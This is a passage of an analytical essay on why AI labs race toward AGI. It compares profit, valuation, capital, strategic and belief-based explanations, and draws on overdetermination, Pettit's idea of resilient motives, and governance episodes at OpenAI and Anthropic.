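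The delay matters more for AI than it did for taxi apps. If bad investments take 15 years to ruin the people who made them, and the labs are right that they could build AGI within five, that ruin will come too late to affect the race.

### Who races, who pays and why no one stops

The claim that profit drives the race conflates three questions: why particular people choose to race, why others fund them, and why no lab can stop alone. The five views differ in which of these questions they answer well.

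| View | Why do individuals race? | Why do others fund them? | Why can't one lab stop alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later profit | They want a share of the profit | Best answer for patient investors | It would lose the sales that repay its past losses |
| Rising valuations | Founders and staff own shares | Investors expect to sell at a higher price | Its share price would probably fall |
| Surplus capital | No answer | Helps explain why so much money is available | No answer |
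| Strategic position | They want to protect or gain a lead | Suppliers and cloud companies want a stake in the winner | Best answer, since rivals would pass it |
| Belief in transformative AI | Best answer for several founders | Explains some early donations | Only if its leaders think rivals are more dangerous |

Losses mainly raise the question of who funds the labs, and the independent labs have mostly raised their money from people who want a return. A critic can therefore defend the claim that profit-seeking investors pay for the race. The labs' financial accounts don't support the claim that their leaders race because they want to be rich, but the critic's argument doesn't depend on that.

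People who blame capitalism for the race are mostly explaining where the money comes from and which labs survive, while people who blame a coordination failure are explaining why no lab can stop alone. Marx combined the two explanations, writing in *Capital* that competition acts on each capitalist as an outside force, regardless of his good or bad will.

Two state-owned labs with no investors could easily race if each feared that the other would get ahead. A single lab with profit-hungry investors and no rivals might be reckless, but it couldn't be racing, because it would have nobody to outpace. A race therefore requires rivalry but not private capital. This is the best argument for the coordination explanation, though it is partly a matter of definition.

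Those who blame capitalism have a stronger argument about the present. No state seems to be paying to keep a lab at the frontier, and the labs that refused investors have mostly dropped out. If private investors left, the race would slow down for at least as long as governments took to replace them. The two sides can still disagree about how long that would be, and that question is more useful than whether the Soviet Union would have built AGI.

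The questions also lead to different remedies. Limiting AI investment would slow the labs but leave them just as afraid of each other. An agreement to slow down would address that fear, but investors who had paid for rapid growth and labs with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute contracts would have reasons to oppose it.

### More than one sufficient cause

Some of these causes work only together. An independent lab needs both people who want to build the model and people who will pay for it, so neither belief nor money is enough by itself. The causes can also strengthen each other. As Merchant notes, talk of AGI brings in investors, customers and recruits. The better models that follow make it easier to believe in AGI.

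In other cases either cause would have been enough alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose a company expects $50 billion of AI spending to protect $100 billion of its existing business and, separately, to earn $80 billion from new products. It would spend the money for either reason alone. An observer who removed the profit from new products and saw no change might conclude that profit had nothing to do with the decision. If he instead removed the defensive motive, he might conclude that defense had nothing to do with it.

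If the cost rises to $120 billion, neither reason is enough alone, but together they are worth $180 billion, so the company still goes ahead. It would then cancel if it lost either one. As frontier models become more expensive, overdetermination, where either motive alone would be enough, should become rarer, and each motive's contribution should become easier to see.

A motive can also matter when it isn't currently influencing behaviour. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, distinguishes why a pattern of behaviour began, why it continues and why it is resilient, meaning that it would survive a disturbance. He imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The posts don't move the ball and may never touch it, but they explain why a gust of wind wouldn't send it off course. Pettit thinks self-interest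 often works like this. People act from habit or principle until doing so harms their own interests too much, and then they start to take those interests into account.

One of Pettit's examples is slavery in the United States. Slave-holders described their duties in more or less religious terms, and Pettit allows that they may have acted on those ideas. Their economic interests would still explain why slavery withstood its opponents until the Civil War.

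A frontier lab could work the same way. Belief in AGI might explain why its founders started it and keep working there, while the shares that staff and investors hold might explain why it is so hard to change the lab's course. The owners' interest in profit would then not show for years, because nothing the lab did would threaten it.

We could detect a motive other than profit only when a lab's leaders tried to do something that would cost its owners a lot. This has happened twice at OpenAI, when its board fired Altman in 2023 and when its profit caps hindered new investment in 2025. Both times the outcome was the one its investors would have wanted, but these are only two cases from one company. Anthropic would be a better test because its shareholders can't outvote its founders, but it hasn't yet had a public conflict of this kind.
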